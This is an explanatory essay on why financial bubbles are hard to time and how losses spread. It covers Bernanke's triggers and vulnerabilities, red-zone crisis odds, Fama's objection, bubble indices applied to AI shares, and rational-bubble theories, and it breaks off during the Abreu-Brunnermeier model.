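# Why the bursting of financial bubbles is hard to time, and how losses spread between sectors

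## Fragility, triggers and contagion: what has to be explained

In a financial bubble, the price of an asset such as shares, houses or land is well above what the asset's future income can justify. Prices eventually fall, often steeply, and some of these falls bring down banks and push economies into recession. Economists have written about such episodes since at least the early 1800s, and they can now describe fairly well the conditions that make a financial system vulnerable. They are much worse at predicting when a particular boom will end, and they have often misjudged how far the damage would spread.

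The crisis of 2007 to 2009 is the standard case. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. The British Academy put her question to a forum of economists, officials, bankers and journalists, and Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, summarised the discussion in a letter to her. They wrote that many people had foreseen trouble. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had repeatedly warned that markets were underpricing risk, and others had warned about rising house prices in Britain and America. But nobody had foreseen the exact form of the crisis, its timing or its ferocity.

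Some people dispute that there were many warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Business Standard called the claim "just plain wrong" and counted only two public warnings in the years before. The disagreement is partly about what counts as foreseeing the crisis. Someone who said in 2004 that houses cost too much could have been right for years without any idea that lending between financial firms would seize up in September 2008.

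### The terms

Most arguments about bubbles depend on what price "future income can justify". A share is a claim on future dividends, and a house is a claim on future rent (or rent saved). In the simplest textbook formula, an asset is worth D / (r − g), where D is next year's payment, r is the return investors require, and g is the rate at which payments grow for ever. With r at 7 percent, the asset is worth about 33 times next year's payment if g is 4 percent, and 50 times if g is 5 percent. Two sensible people who differ by one percentage point about long-run growth could therefore disagree widely about the price, with one valuing the asset about 50 percent higher than the other.

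People usually say *bubble* when no defensible assumptions about growth and returns can justify the price, as with the internet companies of 1999 that had no profits and little revenue. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jorda, Schularick and Taylor (2015) add that economists typically reserve the word for prices that diverge from fundamental value in an asymmetric, explosive manner (reprinted in Macrosynergy's *The toxic combination of leverage and bubbles*).

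A *crash* is a large, fast fall in the price of an asset or group of assets. For example, American share prices fell between early 2000 and the autumn of 2002, cutting households' stock wealth by 46 percent. A *financial crisis* is widespread failure or near-failure among banks and other lenders, as in the autumn of 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and governments had to prop up many of its peers.

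A crash does not always bring a financial crisis, and researchers distinguish between the two. Sufi and Taylor (2021) explain in their research survey, *Financial crises*, that most scholars date a crisis by the closure of a large part of the banking system or by a large government rescue. Their own definition excludes stock market crashes. The distinction matters partly because crises are costly. In rich countries since 1870, about one peacetime recession in four has come with a financial crisis. Six years after a crisis, income per head is on average 5 to 6 percent below its earlier trend.

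*Fragility* means the features of a system that turn a small shock into a large loss; central banks also call it "vulnerability". Before 2008, for example, many firms paid for long-term mortgage investments with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks. Another feature is *leverage*, a firm's assets divided by its own capital. A firm that buys $100 of mortgages with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of its own has a leverage of 10, and a 10 percent loss on the mortgages wipes out its capital.

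A *trigger* is the event that starts a crash or crisis, such as the losses on risky American home loans revealed in 2007. *Contagion* is the spread of losses from one firm, market or sector to others through the links between them. For example, when Lehman failed, a money market fund (a pool of supposedly cash-like investments) that held its short-term debt could no longer value its shares at a full dollar, and investors pulled their money out of other funds as well.

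Some economists would drop "bubble" from this list. The best known is Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who argues that nobody has shown how to identify a bubble before it bursts. The formula above lends this view some support, because if investors lower their forecast of growth from 5 percent to 4, the price falls by a third without anyone having been foolish. But even if a crash is the arrival of bad news, as Fama holds, we still have to explain why the news came when it did and why so many prices moved together. Regulators have the same problem whichever side is right. In *Monitoring the Financial System*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2013) said that for financial stability he worried less about whether a price was justified on average than about the chance of a sharp move. Prices far from their historical norms seemed to him more prone to such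 moves, even if markets are generally efficient.

### Triggers and vulnerabilities

Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the crisis, drew a useful distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012). Triggers were the events that set off the crisis, and vulnerabilities were the existing weaknesses that spread and amplified the first losses. The vulnerabilities he listed included high leverage, dependence on short-term loans, poor risk management, and securities so opaque that they hid who was exposed to what. He also listed failures of government: gaps in the law, supervisors who did not use their powers, and the lack of an agency responsible for the system as a whole.

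Bernanke's own example of a trigger is subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. By the data available at the time, Americans owed well under $1 trillion on these loans in 2007, though some later estimates are somewhat higher. Lenders stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars, but Bernanke pointed out that the world's stock markets quite often lose more than that on paper in a single day, with little effect. Subprime losses can therefore explain the crisis only if something amplified them.

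In his account, the losses multiplied because of how financial firms had funded their mortgage investments. Banks and other firms had packaged the loans into securities, and the holders of those securities had financed them with very short-term borrowing. Once house prices fell, the short-term lenders could not tell where the losses would land, so they asked for more collateral or stopped lending. The borrowers then had to sell, which pushed prices down and weakened everyone else who held similar assets. This gave the remaining lenders another reason to stop lending.

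The Federal Reserve now organises its monitoring around this distinction. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for May treats shocks as inherently hard to predict and vulnerabilities as something officials can watch build up or recede. The Fed tracks four vulnerabilities: asset prices that are high relative to fundamentals, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage among financial firms, and funding that investors can withdraw at short notice. In May, share valuations were high and hedge funds were close to their record leverage, while businesses and households owed less, relative to the size of the economy, than at any time since the early 2000s. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a news account of the next edition, reports that by November hedge fund leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) for the same month describes share valuations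 as dependent on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI companies, but neither this nor the Fed's readings show when prices might fall.

Vulnerabilities can be harder to see than triggers, as Bernanke's record suggests. *Bernanke Says He Failed to See Financial Flaws* (Chan, 2010) reported that he had told Congress in 2007 that the subprime trouble was "likely to be contained", and that three years later he admitted he had failed to recognise the flaws in the system that amplified it. He missed these flaws partly because many of the firms concerned did not have to report their positions to any regulator. Vulnerabilities are even harder to judge after a long calm, which may mean that the system is sound or that people have stopped taking precautions. As Bernanke noted in 2013, financial firms seem to take more risk when the economy has been stable for a long time.

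### Whether, when and how far

People discussing bubbles tend to conflate three questions: whether a crash is likely, when it will start, and how far the losses will spread. In the years before 2008, many people were right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

Sufi and Taylor describe two broad views of what makes a crisis likely. In one, crises strike at random, when bad news arrives or depositors panic, and cannot be predicted. In the other, the danger builds up during the preceding boom. They think the evidence clearly favours the second view, because crises tend to follow rapid growth in credit and asset prices, and they call crises predictable at a horizon of three to five years. They also say the immediate triggers remain just as important to understand. A window of several years is much more useful to a regulator deciding how much capital banks should hold than to an investor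 deciding whether to sell this month.

A crash can be nearly certain to happen eventually and still be hard to time. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If a boom has a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a month, the chance that it survives n months is 0.98 to the power n, which is 78 percent for one year and 48 percent for three. The average wait for the crash is 1 / 0.02, or 50 months.

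Now suppose that borrowing rises and the hazard rate doubles to 4 percent a month. An analyst who notices this has found something important, but there is still a 61 percent chance that the next twelve months will pass without a crash. If they do, the analyst's clients may well have stopped listening to the warnings. Timing a real crash is harder still, because the hazard rate changes over time and nobody can observe it directly. Each boom bursts only once, so any estimate has to pool many booms that may not be much alike.

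Bernanke gave two reasons why the crisis was hard to anticipate. One, a further obstacle to timing, is that panics are to a significant extent self-fulfilling, because each lender's decision to leave depends on what other lenders seem likely to do. The other, which has more to do with how far losses spread, is that the weaknesses that amplified this panic had developed outside the traditional banks. In a September 2010 speech, published by ForexLive (2010), he spoke of how difficult it is to predict how trouble in one market or institution will affect the whole of such a complex system.

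Bernanke (2018) distinguished failing to anticipate the crisis from underestimating its effect on the economy, and argued that the two have different implications for economics. He saw the first as more a failure of economic engineering and management than of economic science, because economists had understood the basic nature of panics since the nineteenth century. This is fair, but understanding panics in general did not enable anyone to predict where this one would break out.

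In another speech, which the research firm Wrightson reposted, Bernanke recalled that policymakers knew house prices might fall but disagreed about how much. They misjudged the consequences because they reasoned from the dot-com bust a few years earlier, when a collapse in technology shares destroyed a great deal of wealth but led to only a mild recession. Besley and Hennessy found the same reasoning behind the broad consensus that it was better to clean up after a bubble than to try to stop it.

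### Why 2008 was not a repeat of 2000

The analogy was reasonable if judged only by the size of the losses. Bernanke took the figures below from the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth.

| | Shares | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the peak | $18.1 trillion (early 2000) | $22.7 trillion (early 2006) |
| Value later | $9.9 trillion (third quarter of 2002) | $18.5 trillion (third quarter of 2008); $16.0 trillion (end of 2011) |
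| Fall from the peak | 46 percent | 19 percent by the third quarter of 2008; 30 percent by the end of 2011 |
| What followed | A short, mild recession and no major financial instability | A financial panic and a severe recession |

By the quarter when Lehman failed, American households had lost about $4 trillion on their homes, roughly half what they had lost on shares six years earlier. Much of the remaining fall in house prices came after the worst of the panic, and Bernanke regarded it as largely a result of the crisis. The smaller initial loss was followed by the worse crisis, the opposite of what a theory based on the size of losses would predict.

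He attributes the difference to who bore the losses. Many kinds of investors shared the dot-com losses. Somebody who owns shares outright is poorer when they fall by 46 percent, but no lender goes unpaid. The mortgage losses fell disproportionately on banks, securities dealers and investment vehicles with very little capital of their own. At a leverage of 25, a 4 percent loss on assets wipes out a firm's capital, and its lenders bear any further losses. Many of these firms could not add up their own exposures, so risks they were supposed to have spread widely had built up at a few of the most indebted companies.

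Two episodes are weak evidence, but a longer record supports the same conclusion. Jorda and colleagues studied housing and share bubbles in 17 countries over 140 years and found that some did enormous economic damage while others did little. Credit explained the difference, because bubbles that grew along with a lending boom raised the risk of a financial crisis and tended to be followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jorda, Schularick and Taylor, 2016), a shorter account for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes share bubbles as relatively benign and housing bubbles with rapid credit growth as the greater danger.

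It is less clear whether debt does its harm mainly through lenders or through borrowers. Bernanke attributes most of the harm to lenders and their panic. Sufi and Taylor attribute more of it to borrowers, who cut their spending when they owe too much, whether or not any bank fails. In their data from 37 countries, a rise in household debt predicted weaker growth over the next five years, and as much as 40 percent of that effect remained after they controlled for financial crises in the same period. They also cite work by Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, who attributed about half of the American job losses of 2007 to 2010 to housing and household debt and the other half to the disruption in financial markets. An even split between lenders and borrowers fits the American evidence better than either explanation alone.

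What follows a credit boom also depends on who borrows. In the studies that Sufi and Taylor review, recessions were much deeper after booms in household credit, while booms in business credit mostly left no visible drag on the economy, except in countries where bankruptcy is slow and costly. One of these studies, by Karsten Müller and Emil Verner, divided business lending in 116 countries by industry. Lending to construction, property and service companies tended to precede a boom, a bust and a higher risk of crisis, while lending to manufacturers and other exporters preceded steady growth without that added risk.

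## What past booms say about the odds of a crash

Economists suspected for generations that credit booms end in crises, but good estimates of how often they do are recent. Two kinds of estimate are now widely used, and people often confuse them. One gives the odds of a financial crisis in a country where debts and asset prices have both grown fast. The other gives the odds of a crash in one industry's shares after a steep rise, whether or not any bank gets into trouble.

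### Credit growth on its own

In 2012 Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor showed that unusually fast growth in lending raises the odds of a financial crisis, though the effect was small. When a year's lending growth was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical departure from the average), the chance of a crisis over the next five years rose by 2.8 percentage points.

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Predictable Financial Crises* with data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and got nearly the same number. They also tracked private debt relative to GDP over three years. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure added 5.3 percentage points to the chance of a crisis within the next three years. Household debt was more informative (9.2 points) than business debt (3.4 points). Still, growth in total private debt accounted for only 2.5 percent of the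 variation in whether a crisis followed. On that evidence, one could fairly agree with Ben Bernanke, Hank Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who led the American response in 2008, that crises are largely unpredictable.

Any such estimate depends on which episodes count as crises. Older lists rely on written accounts of bank runs, failures and rescues, and they disagree. Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong (2021) added a more objective measure, bank share prices, for 46 countries back to 1870. They count an episode as a crisis if bank shares fell by more than 30 percent and many banks failed, or if panicked lenders and depositors pulled short-term money out of banks. Their list adds several crises that earlier lists had missed and removes some spurious ones. For Britain, it has crises beginning in 1973, 1991 and 2008, while an older list by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff also includes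 1984 and 1995.

Greenwood and colleagues use the newer list, which gives them 50 crises. In an average year, a country has about a 4 percent chance of a crisis beginning.

### The red zone

The results become much stronger when debt and asset prices grow fast at the same time. Greenwood and colleagues call this combination the *red zone* and define it separately for businesses and households.

A country is in the business red zone if, over the previous three years, its business debt has grown by more than about 9 percent of GDP and its share prices have risen by more than about 30 percent after inflation. Debt growth above that cut-off is in the top fifth of all the country-years in the sample, and share price growth above its cut-off is in the top third. For the household red zone, the cut-offs are a rise in household debt of 7.6 percent of GDP and a rise in house prices of about 13.5 percent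 after inflation. The researchers combine debt and prices because the two tend to rise together when lenders have become more willing to lend, and loans made on easy terms are the ones that later go bad.

The table gives the share of cases, in percent, in which a crisis began within the stated time.

| Situation | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13.3 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 48.0 |
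| Household red zone | 14.0 | 26.3 | 36.8 | 41.2 |
| Middling growth in business debt and share prices | 4.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 10.2 |

The commonly quoted 40 percent chance of a crisis within three years is a round number for the two red zones together. In normal times, when neither debt nor prices have grown unusually fast, the chance of a crisis within three years is about 7 percent.

Crises were much less common when only business debt or only share prices had risen sharply. When business debt had grown very fast but share prices had done badly, a crisis followed within three years in 19 percent of cases. When share prices had soared but business debt had grown least, the figure was about 12 percent. This agrees with the longer record of Jorda and colleagues, in which bubbles without a lending boom did relatively little damage.

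Businesses and households seldom overheat at the same time. It happened in only 19 country-years, and a crisis followed within three years in 15 of them, or 79 percent. That rate is high, but it comes from very few separate episodes. Japan in 1988 and 1989, and Spain and Iceland from 2005 to 2007, account for eight of the 19 observations.

A country's crisis risk also depends on booms elsewhere. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Taking this into account, Greenwood and colleagues put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37 percent, and its crisis began in 2008. By the same method, Israel's crisis risk in 2001, when it was the only country in the business red zone, was about 22 percentage points above normal. Denmark's risk in 2007, when other economies were also overheated, was 56 points above normal.

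### How long the wait can be

A 40 percent chance of a crash within three years leaves the timing very uncertain. A simple calculation illustrates this, assuming that the hazard rate stays constant.

If h is the monthly chance of a crisis, the chance of getting through 36 months without one is (1 − h)^36. Setting this equal to 60 percent gives an h of about 1.4 percent. The median wait for a crisis is then 49 months, or about four years. An 80 percent range for the date runs from about 7 months to over 13 years, since one such country in ten would have its crisis sooner and one in ten would have it later.

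In normal times, when the chance of a crisis within three years is 7 percent, the same arithmetic gives a monthly risk of 0.2 percent. Entering the red zone therefore multiplies the risk by about seven. That is a very large change for bank supervisors, but the chance that no crisis will begin in the following month is still more than 98 percent.

A constant hazard fits the household data well for the first three years after a red-zone reading. The table above implies that the chance of a crisis starting in a given year, if none had begun yet, was about 14 percent in each of those years, then halved to 7 percent in the fourth. For businesses, the chance rose from 13 percent in the first year to 15 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, then fell to 5 percent in the fourth, close to the normal rate.

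The long tail in the illustration is therefore misleading. A country that leaves the red zone and goes four years without a crisis has probably escaped one. But the count restarts with every further year in the red zone, and booms can last. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that its chance of a crisis within three years rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. Someone who sold all their bank shares at the first signal in 2002 would have sold about five years before the crisis.

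For crises that followed a red-zone signal, the first signal came on average 2.9 years ahead for businesses and 3.7 years ahead for households, which is enough time to make banks raise more capital.

### Missed crises and false alarms

A warning system can fail by missing a crisis or by giving a false alarm. The next table counts both kinds of error. Each year that a country is in the red zone counts as one signal, and a crisis counts as caught if at least one signal came in the three years before it.

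| Rule | Signals | Signals with a crisis within three years | Crises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45 percent) | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37 percent) | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36 percent) | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 15 (79 percent) | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20 percent) | 41 of 50 |

Watching for either red zone would have caught 64 percent of the crises, but, coincidentally, 64 percent of the signals would have been false alarms. The *yellow zone* in the last row is a looser test, which requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. It would have caught 82 percent of the crises, but it would have put a country on alert in two years out of five. Seven of the nine crises it missed came soon after an earlier crisis, before a new boom had time to develop, as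 in Japan in 1997 and 2001.

Any choice of cut-offs involves a trade-off between missed crises and false alarms. When Greenwood and colleagues made the business test so strict that a crisis followed 80 percent of the signals, it caught only a fifth of the crises. When they loosened it enough to catch 80 percent of the crises, a crisis followed only 21 percent of the signals.

Some of the false alarms were early warnings. Sweden was in the business red zone from 1987 to 1989 and had a crisis in 1991, so the 1987 signal missed the three-year limit by one year and counts as false. The American signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false under the same rule. But Sweden's 1998 signal was wrong, since its next crisis came ten years later.

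Economic growth was close to normal after false alarms, but output three years after a correct signal was about 5 to 7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Greenwood and colleagues assume, from earlier research, that a crisis costs about one and a half years' GDP in total, because output never fully returns to its old path. They conclude that ignoring every such warning is justified only if officials think false alarms are extremely expensive.

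The argument has a gap because normal growth after a false alarm only shows what happens when a harmless boom runs its course. The cost of intervening depends on what happens when officials cut a harmless boom short. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of how much different interventions would prevent or cost. But a crisis is so expensive that mild measures, such as asking banks to hold somewhat more capital, seem easy to justify when there is a 40 percent chance of one.

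### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he holds that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. He argues that shares that had risen a great deal did not, on average, have unusually low returns afterwards. Many famous booms are famous only because they crashed. He also points out that after the economist Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, prices doubled before they fell.

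*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) responds to Fama by examining the returns of 48 American industries since the 1920s. It identifies every case in which an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, it also requires a gain of at least 50 percent over five years. It defines a crash as a fall of 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years.

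They found 40 such run-ups, and 21 of them ended in a crash. The odds of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up, and 107 run-ups in 31 other countries showed a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage of run-ups followed by a crash within two years.

| Gain over the previous two years (in total and over the market) | American industries | Foreign sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14 | 24 |
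| At least 50 percent | 20 | 36 |
| At least 100 percent | 53 | 50 |
| At least 150 percent | 80 | 67 |

On average returns, however, the study supports Fama's point. After a run-up of 100 percent, the industry gained another 7 percent on average in the first year and lost that gain by the end of the second. That is a poor return, since Treasury bills would have earned roughly 10 percent over the two years, but the rest of the stock market did no better.

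More than half of these industries crashed, yet the average return across all of them was no worse than the market's because the others did very well. The 21 that crashed lost 42 percent on average over two years, and the 19 that did not gained 46 percent, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancel out. Health-care shares, for instance, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by over 65 percent a year for three more years. An investor who sold every industry after it doubled would have avoided large losses but missed gains of about the same size.

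Crashes are also hard to time. Even in the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked about six months after the run-up first met the test, and they rose another 30 percent on the way. A share that gains 30 percent and then falls 40 percent is only 22 percent below where it was at the signal. In nine of the cases, the crash began within three months, and the industry lost 41 percent in the first year. In the other twelve, it gained 22 percent in the first year. Anyone betting on a fall would have lost money during that rise, which helps explain why informed investors often hold on. German technology shares peaked 23 months after they first met the test.

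Greenwood, Shleifer and You do better when they look at more than the size of the rise. The run-ups that crashed tended to have these features:

- The industry's shares had become more volatile over the previous year, compared with other shares.
- More of the gain had come in the second year than in the first, so that the price was accelerating.
- Younger companies had risen more than older ones.
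- Many companies had issued new shares. In March 1999, nearly half of American software companies had either gone public or increased their share count by at least 5 percent within a year.
- The stock market as a whole was expensive relative to its past earnings.

Heavy trading was just as common in the run-ups that kept going as in those that crashed, so it was not a useful clue. Fast sales growth also did not distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that did not. An investor using the useful clues could have beaten the market over two years or more, but rarely over one year. The researchers warn that the investor would have needed to know in advance which clues would work.

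This partly refutes Fama. A crash is much more likely after a big run-up, which his focus on average returns hides. At gains of 150 percent, the averages also begin to contradict him, with returns over the next two years 28 percentage points below those of Treasury bills, although this comes from only 15 cases. But a high chance of a crash doesn't prove that investors were irrational, since bad news may have caused the fall. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a further difficulty that Fama has long stressed. Any test of whether a price is too high also tests the model of what the price should be, so if the price differs from the model's estimate, the model may be wrong.

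### How far to trust the odds

The most serious weakness of both studies is that they have few independent cases. The 40 American run-ups include four industries from the dot-com boom and at least four from the boom of the late 1920s. If all 40 were independent, 21 crashes would be consistent with a true crash rate anywhere between about 37 and 68 percent. If the clustering leaves the equivalent of 15 independent cases, a number chosen only for illustration, the range widens to roughly 30 to 75 percent. Even the low end is about twice the normal rate of 14 percent, so crashes are probably more likely than usual after a run-up, but 53 percent is only a rough estimate of how likely.

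The foreign run-ups are a useful but not fully independent check, because nearly nine-tenths of those data are from 1996 or later and many countries shared the same technology and commodity booms.

The red zone has the same problem, because business red zones came in three international waves (1983 to 1989, 1997 to 1999 and 2004 to 2007) and household ones in two. Greenwood and colleagues therefore allow for the links between neighbouring years and between countries when they judge the statistical significance of their results. In one of their tests, this cuts the t-statistic, the ratio of an effect to its margin of uncertainty, from 5.6 to 3.1. That is still above the usual threshold of 2, but by much less.

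Critics can also object that the thresholds rely on hindsight, since nobody in 1985 could have known that growth in business debt of 9 percent of GDP would turn out to be in the top fifth of all cases up to 2012. The researchers recalculated the cut-offs for each year using only the data available by then. The extra risk fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business red zone, and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone. They also ended the analysis in 2000 to check whether the results depended on the 2008 crisis. The business results barely changed, and the household results became stronger.

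Anyone who studies crises after 2008 knows to look at credit and house prices, but that choice probably doesn't rest on hindsight alone, because economists had linked debt and asset prices to crises earlier. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger had described debt-fuelled booms and busts by the 1970s. In 2002, five years before the crisis began, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe reported that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking crises in 34 countries.

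The business red zone predicted crises about as well in developing countries as in rich ones. The household red zone had almost no predictive value in developing countries, though the sample there is only 106 country-years.

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2012), Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tried to explain why some countries suffered more than others in 2008. They tested more than sixty possible causes, including rises in share and property prices, across 107 countries. They could not link most of the commonly suspected causes to the damage, and they became sceptical of early-warning systems, which have the harder task of predicting timing as well.

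The German example suggests part of the answer, which is that a country can have a crisis because its banks bought bad loans made abroad. Rose and Spiegel deliberately left out this kind of contagion between countries. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in the red zone to their forecasts, the variation they could explain rose from about 11 to 19 percent. So a good part of what economists can predict is that the world as a whole has entered a dangerous period, and they are less good at predicting which countries will be hit hardest.

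### Machine-learning models

The red zone is a crude measure based on two yes-or-no conditions for each sector. Machine-learning models can weigh many indicators and find combinations that researchers did not think of. Kristina Bluwstein and co-authors tested several such models in *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction* (2020), using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of the models predicted crises left out of their training data better than logistic regression, the standard statistical method.

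The most useful indicators were two familiar ones, credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). A small or negative gap was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast. The algorithms' gain therefore came largely from handling combinations of indicators better, which is also why the red zone improves on credit growth alone. The shortage of cases still limits the algorithms, because they are trained on much the same crises as other methods.

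A newer approach is to analyze what people wrote at the time. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, describes an index built by economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge. They used a language model to go through about 796,000 articles from 170 years of The Economist, found about 468,000 that discussed financial markets substantively, and scored each of those for signs of speculation. Three statistical models then turned the scores into a probability that a bubble was under way. The index was at 94 percent for the period before the dot-com crash.

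Financial journalists have tended to overstate the risk of a crash. According to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, press coverage on average implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, while the true frequency was 5.7 percent. The useful signal is whether journalists are more worried than usual. By that measure, the index gave a signal in 74 percent of past bubble periods, but judging its reliability would also require knowing how often it signalled a bubble when there was none.

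Other research gives some reason to be cautious about using media alarm to time a sale, because coverage can be right about a bubble but peak too early. *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, a Firstlinks column by the investment strategist Joachim Klement, summarises work by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on American shares that soared and then lost at least half their value. Talk of a bubble in Yahoo's shares was most intense about a year before the peak. By the time the shares began to collapse, the proportion of articles calling them a bubble had fallen by about half. GameStop was an exception, as the press called it a bubble in 2021 while it was still inflating. Even after the peak, about a quarter of the shares studied took more than a year to fall by half.

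### The measures applied to AI shares

Several people have applied these tests to the AI boom. *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* (Rivas, December 2025) reports an analysis by Pat Tschosik of Ned Davis Research, who used the same run-up thresholds as Greenwood, Shleifer and You. Semiconductor companies met the thresholds, but the American technology sector as a whole did not, because its two-year lead over the market had peaked at 69 points. On 30 October 2025, shares that met the test, including Nvidia, made up 17.9 percent of the value of the S&P 500, compared with 31.5 percent at the peak in March 2000. Taken literally, the historical record implies that an industry that meets the test has a slightly better than even chance of falling 40 percent within two years. Tschosik stressed that the test does not indicate when a peak will come.

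A month later, Robin Greenwood went through his own list of clues on American public radio. He told Guo (2026), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, that AI shares were expensive, though less so than at the height of past bubbles, and that parts of the market had become more volatile, but that he saw little acceleration. He called the market an "early bubble" and added that none of the clues is conclusive.

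Owen Lamont, an economist and fund manager, regards the issue of new shares as a feature of every bubble since 1720. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he saw no flood of them and therefore no bubble. By June he was warning that "the season of chaos is at hand", according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm*. In late November 中财网 reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance of a bubble in American shares to 70 percent, and that Nvidia stood about 48 percent below its peak. A fall of that size across the chip industry would meet the study's definition of a crash, but a fall in one company's shares does not show that the industry has crashed.

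The press index put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at up to 97 percent, the highest estimate from its models. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, urged business leaders to prepare for a crash. The 97 percent figure is the probability that a bubble existed, and the probability of a crash within any particular period is lower.

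Revenue is a good reason to think that an industry has a future, but a weaker reason to expect its shares to avoid a crash, because sales were growing fast in the American run-ups that crashed as well as in those that did not. Those who think that much of the AI boom is sound usually point to revenue. Wang and Chen find signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, but they see solid support for the largest listed suppliers, such as Nvidia, which had quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion.

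The credit test is more reassuring. The Federal Reserve reported in May 2026 that American businesses and households had low debts, so the country was probably not in a red zone, which is defined by rapid growth in debt. Past booms therefore suggest that a crash in AI shares was considerably more likely than a banking crisis. But the red zone measures the debts of a whole country, so a few data-centre builders could borrow heavily for some time without their debts showing up in it.

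## Why investors who see a bubble keep holding it

Selling out of a bubble early is expensive. Even the industry booms that ended in a crash gained another 30 percent over about six months after they first looked dangerous. An investor who sees a bubble therefore has a reason to stay in it if she thinks she can get out before the others. If enough investors sold instead, the bubble would end, which is why economists such as Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama expected skilled investors to correct large pricing errors. Investors can't all get out first, so it takes some theory to explain why sensible people would try.

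### Why the end has to be uncertain

Suppose everyone knew that a bubble would burst on Friday. Everyone would try to sell on Thursday, so the price would fall on Thursday instead. Knowing this, everyone would try to sell on Wednesday, and so on back to the present. Economists call this reasoning *backward induction*, and it implies that a bubble with a known end could never start. A known maximum price has the same effect. Nobody would pay the maximum with no prospect of selling for more, so nobody would pay the price just below it either.

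In 1982 Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described a bubble that rational investors would be willing to hold even though it bursts with probability q in each period. Investors can earn the interest rate r elsewhere, so the bubble part of the share price has to grow by r on average. Since that part is worth nothing after a crash, it must grow by a factor of (1 + r) / (1 − q) in each period it survives.

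If interest is 0.5 percent a month and the chance of a crash is 2 percent a month, the overpriced part has to grow by about 2.6 percent a month, or 35 percent a year. If the chance of a crash rises to 4 percent, the required growth rises to 4.7 percent a month. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that Blanchard and Watson allowed the risk of a crash to depend on the bubble's age or size. If the risk rises with age, the price has to accelerate, as it did in many of the industry run-ups that crashed.

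Investors in such a bubble can be certain that it will collapse and still have no reason to sell today. But the theory requires that the bubble have no upper limit, or backward induction applies again. The bubble must also have been there since the share's first day of trading, as Diba and Grossman showed in *On the Inception of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*. If the overpricing is zero today, its expected value tomorrow is also zero, and since a share price can't fall below zero, a share can't have a negative bubble to balance a positive one. This requirement fits poorly with the late 1990s, when companies that had been on the market for years, such as Cisco, soared along with the new ones. The theory also assumes the crash probability q without explaining what makes the bubble burst.

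### Waiting for others to notice

In a later theory, from *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), the crash depends on what investors know about one another. The theory starts with a boom justified by good news, such as a new technology. At a random date, fundamentals stop growing as fast as the price, but over-optimistic investors keep pushing the price up at the same rate.

Well-informed investors then discover the overpricing one after another, over a period of η years. Each knows when she noticed but not whether she was among the first or the last. No single investor has enough money to bring the price down. The price drops to its fundamental value once a fraction κ of the informed investors have sold, because the optimists can't absorb any more shares. If fewer than that sell, the bubble bursts by itself when it reaches a maximum size.

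An investor who has noticed the bubble has to weigh two things. Each year that she stays in, she earns g − r more than she would on a safe investment. If the bubble bursts while she is in it, she loses β, the share of the price that is overpricing. With a hazard rate of h, her expected loss is h × β a year, so she should sell once

h > (g − r) / β

The hazard rate is the investor's own estimate, given what she knows, of how likely the bubble is to burst in the next moment if it hasn't already. It rises as she waits, because the bubble must be at least as old as her knowledge of it.

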